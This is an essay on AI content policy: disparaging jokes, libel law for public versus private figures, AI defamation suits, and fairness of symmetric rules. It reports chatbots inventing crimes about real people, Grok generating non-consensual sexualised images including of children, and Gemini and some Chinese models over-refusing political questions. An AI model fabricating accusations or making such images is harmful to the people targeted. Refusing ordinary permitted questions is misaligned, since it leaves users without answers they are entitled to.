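### Jokes that release prejudice

The psychologist Thomas Ford and colleagues have spent years testing whether disparaging jokes lead listeners to discriminate. They theorize that people who dislike a group usually hide it because they expect disapproval. A disparaging joke puts these listeners in an uncritical mood, and if they go along with it, they come to think the people around them would accept treating the group badly. In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, Ford compares norms of acceptable behaviour to a rubber band that sexist jokes stretch.

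Based on this theory, Ford and colleagues predicted that jokes would release prejudice against groups whose acceptance is still in flux, such as Muslims and gay people in the United States at the time of the studies. They predicted no effect for groups that nearly everyone feels free to despise, such as terrorists and racists, because people aren't holding back their prejudice against those groups.

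In one of three experiments, 101 non-Muslim Americans read jokes about Muslims, serious statements with much the same content, or neutral jokes. They then read about a shop manager who wouldn't let a new employee serve customers in a burqa, and rated how bad they would feel if they had done the same. In another, 205 people read jokes about Muslims, jokes about terrorists or neutral jokes, and then played a prison warden deciding how much access prisoners should have to things like showers, books and visits. In the last, 162 white heterosexual students recommended real-sounding budget cuts for student organisations that included either a gay group or a group devoted to the advancement of white people.

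The table gives standardised slopes, which measure how strongly participants' prejudice against a group predicted what they did. More prejudice predicted less guilt, fewer privileges and larger cuts, so the first two outcomes have negative slopes. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Decision | Group affected | After jokes about that group | After neutral jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt about discriminating | A Muslim employee | −0.63 | −0.07 (n.s.) |
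| Privileges for prisoners | Muslims | −0.68 | −0.36 |
| Privileges for prisoners | Terrorists | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.13 (n.s.) |
| Budget cuts | Gay student group | 0.61 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Budget cuts | Racist student group | 0.30 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) |

The pattern fits the prediction. The serious statements about Muslims also had less effect than the jokes, and their slope of −0.17 could easily be due to chance. If jokes do have more effect, a model that refuses to write a hostile paragraph about a group but will write the same thing as a joke is refusing the less harmful version.

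The evidence that jokes about despised groups are harmless is much weaker. The budget experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of joke and organisation, so the slope of 0.30 for the racist group is compatible both with no link and with one as strong as the 0.61 for the gay group. In the prison experiment, almost everybody hated terrorists (an average of 7.9 on a nine-point scale), so prejudice varied too little to predict much.

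In the prison experiment, prejudice against Muslims predicted harsher treatment of Muslim prisoners nearly as strongly after jokes about terrorists (−0.62) as after jokes about Muslims. Ford and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a joke about terrorists is "just a joke". Their own result suggests that jokes about an acceptable target can hurt a group that people associate with it. For example, jokes about bankers might hurt Jews.

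None of this quite compares punching up with punching down, because terrorists and racist student clubs aren't powerful. *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* (2019), which Ford co-wrote, comes closer. In Santiago, Chile, jokes about gay men made prejudice against them seem more acceptable than serious disparaging comments did, and the effect spread to other groups whose social acceptance was changing. Jokes about politicians had no such effect.

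People in Santiago already thought prejudice against politicians completely acceptable, and the theory explains the result by that alone, not by politicians' power. It predicts that jokes could release prejudice against a rich and influential minority that people still feel they ought to respect. It also predicts that jokes don't have this effect for a powerless group that everyone openly despises, but that isn't a good reason to write such jokes. So even if the theory is true, it doesn't support deciding which jokes an AI should write by how powerful the target is.

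There are also reasons to doubt the theory. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated a 2013 experiment that Thomae had helped run. The original had 107 participants and found that men high in hostile sexism reported more willingness to commit hypothetical rapes after reading sexist jokes. Two preregistered replications, with 530 men in total, didn't find this, and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Across all three studies, the data were about 25 times as likely if the jokes had no such effect as if they did.

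Earlier replications had mixed results. Thomae's original paper included one that worked, while a Spanish team found that sexist jokes raised the men's scores but did not find that the effect depended on hostile sexism. The 2023 replications had no attention checks, and participants thought even the control jokes were fairly sexist. These replications also tested a different outcome from the experiments on Muslims and gay people, which still lack a preregistered replication of this kind.

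In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people about a minute of stand-up by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik that was either sexist or offensive but not sexist. The sexist clip didn't increase support for benevolent sexism, the view that women are delicate and need protecting. But the researchers didn't measure hostile sexism, and they don't consider the result strong evidence for or against Ford's theory.

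They did find a small effect on women. After the sexist clip, women were less interested than men in taking a leadership role (*d* = 0.37), but there was no such gap after the other clip. The direct comparison between women who saw the two clips just missed significance (*p* = .052). Neither result is strong evidence, but they suggest that a joke can affect its targets even if it doesn't change the rest of the audience's attitudes.

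### The case against ranking targets

Many critics think the distinction between punching up and punching down is confused. The Ethics Centre's *Punching up* accepts that white men like its author are currently at the top, but argues that there is no natural order below them and that positions change. The Washington Examiner's *Feeling punchy* denies that people could ever agree on a single scale.

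Both sides often bring up Charlie Hebdo, the French magazine that had published cartoons of Muhammad before gunmen murdered members of its staff in 2015. Some critics had accused it of punching down at a powerless minority. Yet a cartoon of Muhammad can mock clerics who have power over millions of people while also hurting French Muslims who can't get a job interview. Electric Literature's *Charlie Hebdo and the Question of Comedy Punching Up or Down*, whose author dislikes racist and sexist art, argues that nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a joke punches up or down. People also seem to credit comedians they already like with punching up. deBoer, in *There is No Such Thing as "Punching Up" or "Punching Down"*, was baffled by a tribute praising Norm Macdonald for punching up, given Macdonald's jokes about rape and Down syndrome.

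Hietalahti (2024) concludes in *Humanistic Ethics of Humor* that the guideline against joking about people with less power is well meant, but that hierarchies are too fluid for it to work as a universal rule and such jokes are sometimes acceptable.

Some cases are easy, even though others are hard. Nobody in the Texas coffee shop needed a theory of power to know why the family left. But the critics do show that a single worldwide ranking of groups by power would often be wrong. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a comedian, who can see the audience. A user who asks a chatbot for a joke about Hindus may not say whether it is for a wedding in Mumbai or a school in England with three Hindu pupils.

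Ranking groups also gives people something to argue about. Under Matsuda's rule, somebody has to decide which groups count as historically oppressed, and those groups get protection that others don't. The Heritage Foundation's *“Hate Speech” and the New Tyranny over the Mind* complains that advocates of such laws define harm very loosely and apply it to select groups. Symmetric rules need a list too, since OpenAI had to decide that its rule would cover race and not parenthood. But once religion is on the list, nobody has to decide whether Catholics or Mormons have suffered more. The symmetric rule therefore leaves much less to argue about, which seems to be the strongest practical point in its favour.

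The rule may also insult the people it is supposed to help. If a model jokes about Swedes, Texans and Catholics but not about Muslims, a Muslim user could reasonably infer that the company thinks Muslims can't take a joke. Other users may resent Muslims for a rule they never asked for. In many families and workplaces, being teased is part of belonging. Hietalahti suggests judging humour partly by whether it includes or excludes people. By that standard, a model could write a joke about how slowly the last hour of a Ramadan fast goes by and refuse one about bombs. It could apply the same standard to jokes about Catholics.

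The objection that matters most to individuals concerns members of dominant groups who have no power themselves. An unemployed white man may have less influence than almost anyone who mocks him. The Ethics Centre complains that people with more power must now accept whatever comes from those with less "without retaliation or reproach". This is plainly unfair to a target who only appears to have more power.

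A defender of Matsuda could answer that a racial insult still does him less harm, because he is vulnerable through his poverty, which an insult about living in a trailer would target. But that doesn't justify contempt for him as a white man. Matsuda's rule doesn't need to justify it, because the rule only settles whom the state may punish. Leaving victims of racism free to voice their anger is a good reason not to prosecute them. A chatbot developer faces a different choice, because the model must either write the insult or refuse. If it refuses, the user can still say whatever she likes about white people in her own words.

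## Why the law protects private people more than public figures

A developer who wants a model to be more careful with people who have less power doesn't have to rank races or religions. American libel law gives less powerful people more protection without such a ranking. Anyone can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation, but a senator has to prove much more than a shop assistant to win. The US Supreme Court created this difference in *New York Times v. Sullivan* and *Gertz v. Robert Welch*. It is probably the best-established legal rule that gives people less protection because they have more power.

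### An advertisement about Alabama

On 29 March 1960, the New York Times printed an advertisement asking for money to defend Martin Luther King. Some of its details were wrong, including the number of times police had arrested King, which it gave as seven instead of four. L. B. Sullivan, an elected official in Montgomery, Alabama, sued. The advertisement didn't name him, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), he argued that its criticism of the police referred to him because he supervised them. A jury awarded him $500,000, although only about 35 copies of the paper had gone to his county.

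The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Since then, public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct have had to prove what the Court called "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term is misleading, because spite is neither necessary nor sufficient. A reporter who hates a senator and publishes a false claim about her is not liable if he honestly believed the claim. Later rulings extended the requirement to public figures outside government.

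The Supreme Court wanted debate on public issues to be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open". If critics have to pay for every honest mistake, they will also keep quiet about true things they might struggle to prove in court. To prevent this, the rule leaves some officials without compensation for false statements about them.

### Gertz's two reasons

Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine published by the far-right John Birch Society falsely called Gertz a Leninist and implied that he had a criminal record. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), Justice Powell wrote for a five-to-four majority of the US Supreme Court that Gertz's part in the family's case hadn't made him a public figure. As a private person, he didn't need to prove actual malice.

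States may therefore let a private person win by proving a lesser fault, usually negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). A private person still has to prove actual malice to get punitive damages, or damages without proof of loss, at least if the statement concerns a public matter.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), Justice Powell, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, gave two reasons for protecting private people more than public figures. Public figures can answer back, because they usually have much better access to "the channels of effective communication". They have also mostly chosen their position, and they "invite attention and comment".

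The first reason is that a false story does the senator less harm if she can persuade people it is false. But Powell conceded in a footnote that a reply seldom undoes the damage, because "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". He thought the second reason mattered more, which is that someone who runs for office has accepted that strangers will discuss her conduct and sometimes get it wrong. She therefore has less of a complaint against them, even if a mistake hurts her badly.

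Neither reason is about money or group standing. A billionaire who avoids publicity may count as private, while a tenant who leads a campaign against her landlord may count as a public figure, at least for statements about the campaign (a "limited-purpose public figure"). The law uses office and fame as rough measures of power. Powell admitted that his generalisations wouldn't hold for everybody, but he preferred a broad rule that publishers could predict to having judges weigh the interests afresh in every case. An AI developer has a similar reason to prefer broad categories, since a model can't investigate how well each target could cope.

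### Challenges to Sullivan, and other countries' rules

Two of the nine justices want to reconsider *Sullivan*. Alan Dershowitz, a well-known lawyer, had sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of remarks he made while defending President Trump during the 2020 impeachment (Whitehurst, 2026). The Supreme Court refused to hear his case on 29 June 2026. Justice Thomas dissented and Justice Gorsuch joined him (Thomas, 2026, *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*), but it takes four votes to hear a case, according to the National Constitution Center's *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free-press precedent*.

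Law & Crime quoted Thomas's complaint that the actual malice standard has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure. Even if he is right, that doesn't affect either of Powell's reasons, because a rule can be sensible even if the Constitution doesn't require it. New York, for example, wrote an actual malice requirement into its own law in 2020.

Lawyers for Steve Wynn, the casino owner, raised a more practical objection in a challenge to *Sullivan* that the Supreme Court also declined to hear. They argued that the rule gives people who libel public figures near-absolute immunity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to revisit defamation rule criticized by Trump*. This seems exaggerated, since California's governor, Gavin Newsom, won a ruling in April 2026 that let his $787 million suit against Fox News go forward, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered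 to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. But few claimants have a governor's resources, and someone who counts as a public figure because of a single campaign has to meet the same standard.

English law doesn't divide claimants into public and private figures. Under the Defamation Act 2013, every claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, judges have looked at the statement's actual effects as well as its words, so they can consider who read it and what those readers could do. This is closer to adding up harm reader by reader than anything in *Gertz*. A post with 200 readers could meet the test if one of them employs the target. Publishers also have a defence if they reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, which depends more on the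 subject than on the claimant's fame.

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Lingens v. Austria* (1986) that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people. But Germany's criminal code has long punished some defamation of politicians more severely than defamation of other people, and in 2021 the legislature extended this to insults. Supporters of such laws can point out that abuse drives people out of local politics. So it isn't obvious to everyone that power should reduce protection, though the American rule makes it seem natural.

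### Answering a false statement in a private chat

Powell's first reason holds only if the target can find out about a false statement and reach the people who heard it. The target usually can when the statement appears in a newspaper article. But if a chatbot tells one user that the senator takes bribes, the senator probably won't find out, and a public denial would mostly spread the story.

Fame still helps people indirectly. Users can easily look up a senator, but a chatbot's claim about a shop assistant may be the only thing they can find about her. A company may also respond faster to somebody famous, as Google seems to have done for Marsha Blackburn.

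The case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google in Delaware, suggests that a quick response may not achieve much. According to his complaint, he posted on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was generating lies about him, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. In the summer of 2025 he sent Google's lawyers two written notices. The false statements he is suing over, including claims that he committed rape and had a criminal record, all came after these notices.

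By contrast, Google quickly corrected an AI summary that had named an illustrator as the alleged murderer of Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in Australia in 1970, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Two cases can't establish a pattern, and one summary may be easier to fix than a chatbot that keeps inventing new crimes, but the cases do show that having an audience doesn't guarantee a correction.

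The first reason is stronger if the user asks for a post to publish, because the senator can then see the post and reply under it, as she could with a newspaper article.

The second reason covers both situations. A senator has accepted that people will argue about her votes, and perhaps that they will use chatbots to do it, but she hasn't agreed to let anyone accuse her of invented crimes. *Sullivan* protects honest mistakes, and a user who has no evidence but asks for a post accusing her of theft isn't making an honest mistake. So the case gives a developer a good reason to let the model criticise senators harshly, but almost no reason to let it make things up about them.

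### What courts have done with AI defamation claims

By June 2026, law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine lawsuits in US courts over allegedly defamatory AI output (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The table lists some of them, along with a German case.

| Claimant | Alleged false statement | Public or private? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, radio host | He embezzled money | Public | Lost to OpenAI in May 2025 |
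| Wolf River Electric, solar company | The state sued it for deceiving customers | Apparently private | Sent back to state court in January 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck, activist | He committed rape and other crimes | Public, by agreement for this stage | Survived Google's motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Jimmy Keene, subject of a television series | He is a convicted murderer | Described as public | Google's motion to dismiss pending in January 2026 |
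| Sergii Grybniak, cryptocurrency entrepreneur | A court found that he committed fraud | Undecided | Newly filed against Google and X in June 2026 |
| Two Munich publishers | They engaged in dubious business practices | Not a category in German law | Won against Google in May 2026, subject to appeal |

Walters presents two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Walters was accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the journalist knew within 90 minutes that this was wrong. The Georgia court classed Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice.

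But his status probably made no difference to the result. The court also held that he would have lost under the negligence standard that applies to private people, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, and that he had no damages to recover. Tedone (2026), an English lawyer, thinks a claimant with the same evidence would also struggle under the serious harm test, because the only person who saw the statement didn't believe it.

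Wolf River's case is closer to what happens to the shop assistant. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that Minnesota's attorney general had taken legal action against the company, which was false. The company noticed the cancellations before it learned the reason. Its complaint describes a customer with a $150,000 contract who left even after the chief executive personally told them the claims were false.

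That customer is a problem for Powell's first reason, because the company could contradict the claim to the customer directly, and a chance to reply isn't worth much if people don't believe the reply. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Volokh wrote in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that its case was considerably stronger than earlier ones because it was apparently a private figure and had evidence of financial losses.

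In Starbuck's case, the parties agreed to treat him as a public figure for Google's motion, so he had to allege actual malice. That standard is awkward for a chatbot because a court has to find the knowledge or recklessness in particular people at the company who were responsible for the statement, and normally nobody there knows what the chatbot is about to tell a user. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the claim proceed partly because Google could have known about the problem from Starbuck's notices and done nothing.

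This ruling came at an early stage, when a claim in Delaware survives if success is merely possible, and Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true. One allegation is that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. That statement is weak evidence, because he accuses the same system of making things up. But if other courts agree about the notices, public figures will have a reason to complain to the company before they sue. This will be easier for a famous person who can pay someone to check chatbot output about him than for most private people.

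Companies also rely on their warnings that AI makes mistakes. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google used this argument against Keene, saying that the disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't take its AI Overviews as fact. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that a Munich court rejected a similar defence, finding that nothing in the overview told readers it might be unreliable. Google could be fined up to €250,000 each time it breaks the court's order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Wolf River's lost contracts suggest that the German judges were more realistic about how people read search results.

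### Harms that fame doesn't reduce

Both of Powell's reasons fail for fake sexual images. A woman can't answer such an image by proving it false, because the people who share it often know it is fake, and it humiliates her anyway. A politician or singer hasn't accepted this by seeking attention, and her fame gives people more photographs to make the images from and a larger audience.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate counts pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had agreed to the images. The sample included singers,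 actors and politicians as well as people with no public profile.

Regulators were concerned about both groups. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. In the same month, a plaintiff brought a class action against Grok's maker, xAI, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent, has no separate rule for public figures, although it excludes matters of public concern.

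That exclusion may matter for satire. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Readers could tell that it was a joke about a man who campaigned on morality. A crude cartoon of a naked president can similarly make a political point. The point of a realistic picture of a politician in a bikini is much harder to find, and someone with a political point could make it without the picture.

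Fame makes threats and the exposure of home addresses more dangerous. In his complaint, Starbuck describes an arrest over a threat to kill him and an FBI investigation into several other threats. A chatbot that falsely calls someone in his position a child rapist could give a stranger a motive to attack him. Some American laws protect officials' home addresses more than ordinary people's. In 2020 a gunman killed Daniel, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at her home in New Jersey. The state then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers have their home addresses removed from websites. A shop assistant with a violent former husband may need that protection at least as much as a judge does, so a model probably shouldn't help anyone find where either woman lives.

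### People made famous against their will

In 1974, Powell thought that people who become public figures through no action of their own would be "exceedingly rare". A person then usually needed a newspaper or a television station to become famous, but today a stranger with a phone can make someone famous in an afternoon.

Courts haven't settled how to classify otherwise private people who attract public attention. In 1985 a federal appeals court treated an air traffic controller as a public figure because he had been on duty when an airliner crashed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a more recent case in which a man was treated as a limited-purpose public figure after giving interviews to a news programme and a late-night talk show. He gave the interviews voluntarily, but two interviews don't give a person a lasting way to answer back. However, the Supreme Court held in 1979 that people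 who defame someone can't use the attention their own statements attracted as a defence.

A woman in a clumsy viral video has the disadvantages of fame without a press office or a career that benefits from attention. A model that counts how often her name appears online will class her with a senator. A better test is whether she sought a public role and whether the request is about that role. She can't object to people discussing the video, but they have no good reason to discuss her marriage.

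### Equal protection that shields the powerful

A developer could avoid these difficulties by protecting everyone as if they were private, but this might help powerful people most. Before *Sullivan*, Alabama's libel law protected everyone in roughly this way. Any citizen could sue, the jury could presume that a damaging statement had caused harm, and the newspaper's main defence was to prove every detail true. In practice the rule was very useful to officials but less useful to a farm worker in Montgomery, because newspapers rarely wrote about him. Justice Hugo Black noted that Alabama officials had eleven libel suits pending against the New York Times, seeking a total of $5.6 million.

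A chatbot that refuses to say anything negative about any named person would be symmetric in the same way. The senator would get most of the benefit, because she makes decisions that people want to criticise. The refusals would harm users with a legitimate complaint about her, and perhaps people who would have learned something from that complaint.

Some models have been too cautious about politicians. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Google's Gemini often declined questions about elections and political figures, and sometimes wouldn't say who the US president was. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics and found that Chinese models refused more often than models from elsewhere. This evidence concerns factual questions, which should be easier for a model to answer than a request for satire. The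 Chinese refusals are also a different problem from Gemini's, because a model that avoids criticising one government while discussing others gives special protection to the people who can punish its developer.

### When the distinction makes sense

A simple calculation shows why a public role can matter even if the target is no better at coping with harm. Suppose that a claim is true with probability *p*, that publishing it does *B* units of good if it is true, and that it does *H* units of harm if it is false. Publishing does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

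*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose exposing a corrupt senator would do 9 units of good and a false accusation would do her 3 units of harm. The story is worth publishing if it is more than 25% likely to be true. If exposing a thieving shop assistant would do 1 unit of good and a false accusation would do 9 units of harm, the threshold is 90%. Even if a false accusation harmed the assistant no more than the senator, the threshold would be 75%. Much of the difference comes from the public's interest in knowing what senators do.

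This calculation is only a rough guide. Courts don't make it, and a 25% chance of being right is a reason to write "these payments need explaining", not "she is a thief". But it helps to identify the requests for which a distinction between public figures and private people makes sense. The distinction suits criticism and satire of what people do in public roles, and reporting on their conduct that may contain honest mistakes. It doesn't suit invented accusations. A user who invents an accusation has no evidence on which to base *p*, so the target's position as a senator doesn't make the request acceptable.

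For a fake sexual image, *B* is usually close to zero, however famous the person is. The calculation doesn't apply to a home address, which does harm because it is true, or to a threat, which contains nothing to verify. An error in a private chat is a harder case. The public's interest in the senator is a reason for the model to discuss her. But her supposed ability to answer back is no reason to be less careful about the facts, because neither she nor the shop assistant can correct a conversation she doesn't know about.

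## Whether unequal harm makes an equal rule unfair

American libel law treats the senator and the shop assistant differently, but that doesn't show that a developer who treats them the same is being unfair. The courts had other reasons for the difference, including the value of political debate. Someone who thinks a symmetric policy is unfair to the shop assistant still has to argue that it is.

The invented theft accusation isn't a good test, because a model shouldn't write it about anybody. Suppose instead that a user asks for a savage post mocking how badly X does her job. If X is a senator, this is ordinary satire. If X is a shop assistant, it could cost her the job, especially if she belongs to a group that people think of as lazy. The case against a model that writes all these posts on request goes like this:

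1. The developer can foresee which people the posts will hurt more.
2. Whoever writes a rule answers for the foreseeable distribution of the harm it does, as well as for its wording.
3. The people who suffer more neither chose nor deserve the extra harm.
4. Another rule would reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.
5. So choosing the symmetric rule is unfair to them.

### Foreseeing harm to strangers

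The developer can foresee that some people like this shop assistant will lose their jobs without knowing anything about her. Suppose one mocking post in 10,000 leads to a private person losing her job, and the model writes a million such posts a year. The developer should then expect about 100 people a year to lose their jobs.

Courts have accepted this kind of foresight. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had guarded a trench in a London pavement with a long-handled hammer, which was enough to warn sighted people. A blind man tripped over it and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because roughly one person in 500 was blind, and the board should have expected blind people to use the pavement.

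Another rule of tort law, that a wrongdoer "takes his victim as he finds him", seems to go further. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), an employer's carelessness let molten metal burn a worker's lip. The burn triggered a cancer to which he was already prone, and he died. Under this rule, the employer had to pay for the worker's death, although nobody could have foreseen it.

This second rule determines how much a wrongdoer owes, and it applies only after a court has found a wrong. If the employer had taken proper care, the worker's vulnerability wouldn't have given him a claim. So critics of symmetric policies can't use the rule to show that writing a mocking post is wrong. *Haley* is the better precedent for them, because the blind man's vulnerability was the reason the precaution in that case wasn't good enough.

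### Answering for what a rule does

In Anatole France's novel *The Red Lily* (1894), a character mocks the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids both rich and poor to sleep under bridges, beg in the streets and steal bread. The law applies to everyone, but only the poor have reason to break it.

People who believe in formal equality can reply that the legislators didn't make anyone homeless. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, defends a similar view of markets, in which "we show equal concern by taking people as we find them" and the government shouldn't correct for the talents and resources they start with. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer owes everyone the same rule and isn't responsible for how well they can bear it. Tort lawyers use almost the same phrase to mean the opposite. For them, taking the victim as you find him means that whoever injures him must pay for the full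 harm, even if his weakness made it worse.

Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument that equality doesn't simply mean identical treatment, in his 1976 essay on the DeFunis case in The New York Review of Books. The University of Washington's law school had rejected Marco DeFunis, but would have admitted him with the same grades if he had been Black. Dworkin distinguished a right to equal treatment, meaning the same share of some benefit or burden, from a right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same respect and concern. He imagined having one dose of medicine and two children with the same disease, one dying and the other only uncomfortable. Flipping a coin to decide which child got the medicine would give them equal treatment but wouldn't show equal concern for them.

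Dworkin concluded that treatment as an equal is the basic right, and that it requires identical treatment only in some cases, such as voting. If he is right, a developer can't defend a symmetric policy just by pointing out that it is symmetric. But the shop assistant's objection doesn't automatically succeed either. Her right is to have her interests considered as fully and sympathetically as anyone else's, and Dworkin allowed that gains to the community can outweigh one person's loss.

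Frej Klem Thomsen, in *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* (2015), defines indirect discrimination as equal treatment that disadvantages people because of their group membership. In one of his cases, a factory owner installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 cm tall can use, and fires everyone shorter. Using rough figures for northern Europe and North America, Thomsen estimates that this would exclude about 24% of men and 92% of women, although the owner never thought about sex. In another case, a hospital assigns doctors by competence and availability alone. Some patients refuse treatment or feel shamed by it because their religion forbids a doctor of the opposite sex to see or touch them.

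If these rules are unfair, the obvious remedy is usually another equal rule. The factory could install adjustable belts, the hospital could let any patient ask for a doctor of their own sex, and the city could let anyone sleep under a bridge, rather than exempting only the poor. So persuading a developer that its symmetric policy is unfair doesn't by itself give it a reason to adopt an asymmetric one.

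Benjamin Eidelson thinks it is a mistake to treat unequal effects as discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, he worries that this would make too many things discriminatory, such as a state's failure to increase funding for middle schools. It would also cover many ordinary decisions by AI developers, such as raising the subscription price, which hurts poor users most, or releasing a model that works best in English, which is worse for people who use other languages.

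Eidelson thinks discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful, meaning that the decision-maker fails to give someone's interests the weight they deserve. Imagine two companies with the same symmetric policy. One examined how the policy affects shop assistants, counted their losses in full, and kept the policy because it doubted that its model could identify private people. The other never thought about shop assistants. Their models write identical posts, so a swap test could not distinguish the companies, but on Eidelson's account only the second seems to have disrespected anyone. Sophia Moreau, who explains indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence, would probably agree.

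Thomsen would object that the assistant loses her job either way. Her loss does seem the same in both cases, but the first company can justify it to her and the second can't. This suggests a modest reading of premise 2, on which whoever makes a rule owes people a justification for its foreseeable effects. On this reading, not every unequal effect is a wrong. It also deals with Eidelson's worry about middle schools, since a state may have a good justification based on its budget.

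### Blaming society, the user or the employer

A developer might answer that it created neither the stereotype nor the insecure job. If a manager fires someone over a joke, both the manager and the society that allows it have been unfair.

Silva (2025) argues in *Justice and AI Fairness* that Rawls's theory of justice, which could seem to support this answer, isn't equipped to condemn a particular biased output because Rawls meant it to judge whole societies by their basic institutions. Silva therefore prefers the work of Iris Marion Young, who explained racism and sexism through institutions and everyday habits.

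Silva uses the example of Jane Elliott, an Iowa schoolteacher who taught her class about racism by telling them that blue-eyed children were better than brown-eyed ones. In Silva's extended version, Elliott also seats the brown-eyed children in a back corner and gets used to not looking there, so a clever girl called Suzy never gets to speak, even though she raises her hand.

Suppose a substitute teacher takes over who has no opinion about eye colour and calls on the first hand she notices. The seating plan isn't her fault, but after a week she ought to see that nobody in the corner has spoken. If she carries on, we can hardly put all the blame on Elliott, because the substitute could easily go round the class in turn. The developer is in a similar position. Rawls wrote that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns "the way that institutions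 deal with these facts".

If a harm comes from millions of acts by millions of people, each of them can say that stopping would make no difference. This excuse works quite well for a person who tells one joke about lazy immigrants, but much less well for a company whose model writes a million of them.

The user's part matters more, because he chose the target and decided to publish. The developer would be more to blame if its model had mocked her unprompted. But the manager can be fully responsible for an unfair dismissal while the developer is still responsible for a policy that made such dismissals more common, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

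### Choice and desert

Premise 3 excludes harms that people have brought on themselves. Versions of it are common in philosophy, because many egalitarians think the point of equality is to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer "through no fault or choice of their own" (Arneson 1999).

Elizabeth Anderson thinks this is the wrong aim. A state that compensates only bad luck has to decide which people are to blame for their own misfortunes. In one of her examples, a soldier takes up smoking in the army and later gets lung cancer, and officials have to decide whether he should have tried harder to resist smoking. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) calls such judgments demeaning and intrusive. They also reward people for presenting themselves as helpless.

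A chatbot that followed premise 3 literally would be worse. Before deciding whether to mock an unemployed man, it would have to work out whether he lost his last job through bad luck or through drinking. It doesn't have the evidence, and it is hard to see why the answer should matter, since a man who lost his job through drinking hasn't agreed to let strangers humiliate him.

The premise does need to mention desert, though, because a shop assistant who swears at customers may lose her job over an accurate complaint that is not unfair to her. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) says his own theory of wrongful discrimination rests on how well off people are, a special concern for the badly off, and desert. A narrower version of premise 3 would be enough for the argument, that the target neither accepted nor deserved this particular harm. This version covers the drinker but not the rude assistant or the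 senator whose voting record attracts satire.

### What another rule would cost

To see when an unequal burden is unfair, Dworkin imagined a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to pay for scholarships. He thought this would wrong them, because the school could raise the same money by spreading the cost among everyone who could afford it. He didn't think the law school that rejected DeFunis had wronged him, because any admissions policy disadvantages somebody, and he saw no other way to get the benefits of admitting more minority students.

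This makes premise 4 more specific. An unequal burden is unfair if a different policy would achieve roughly the same good without a comparable burden on anyone. For mocking posts, one such policy would be for the model to write satire about public conduct but decline to write savage posts about named private people at work. The public would keep nearly everything it values in satire. Users would lose some chances to vent about a waiter, but the model could still help them complain to the restaurant. The developer would also have to accept some mistakes about who counts as private.

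The premise is much harder to satisfy if the new rule allows racial insults against some groups. Any rule that replaces a symmetric one has to answer the argument that critics used against the old one, and an unemployed white man could make that argument against this rule. He could say that the developer was able to foresee the rule would hurt people like him, that he did nothing to deserve it, and that users would lose almost nothing if the AI refused racial insults about everyone.

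### Worse without being unfair

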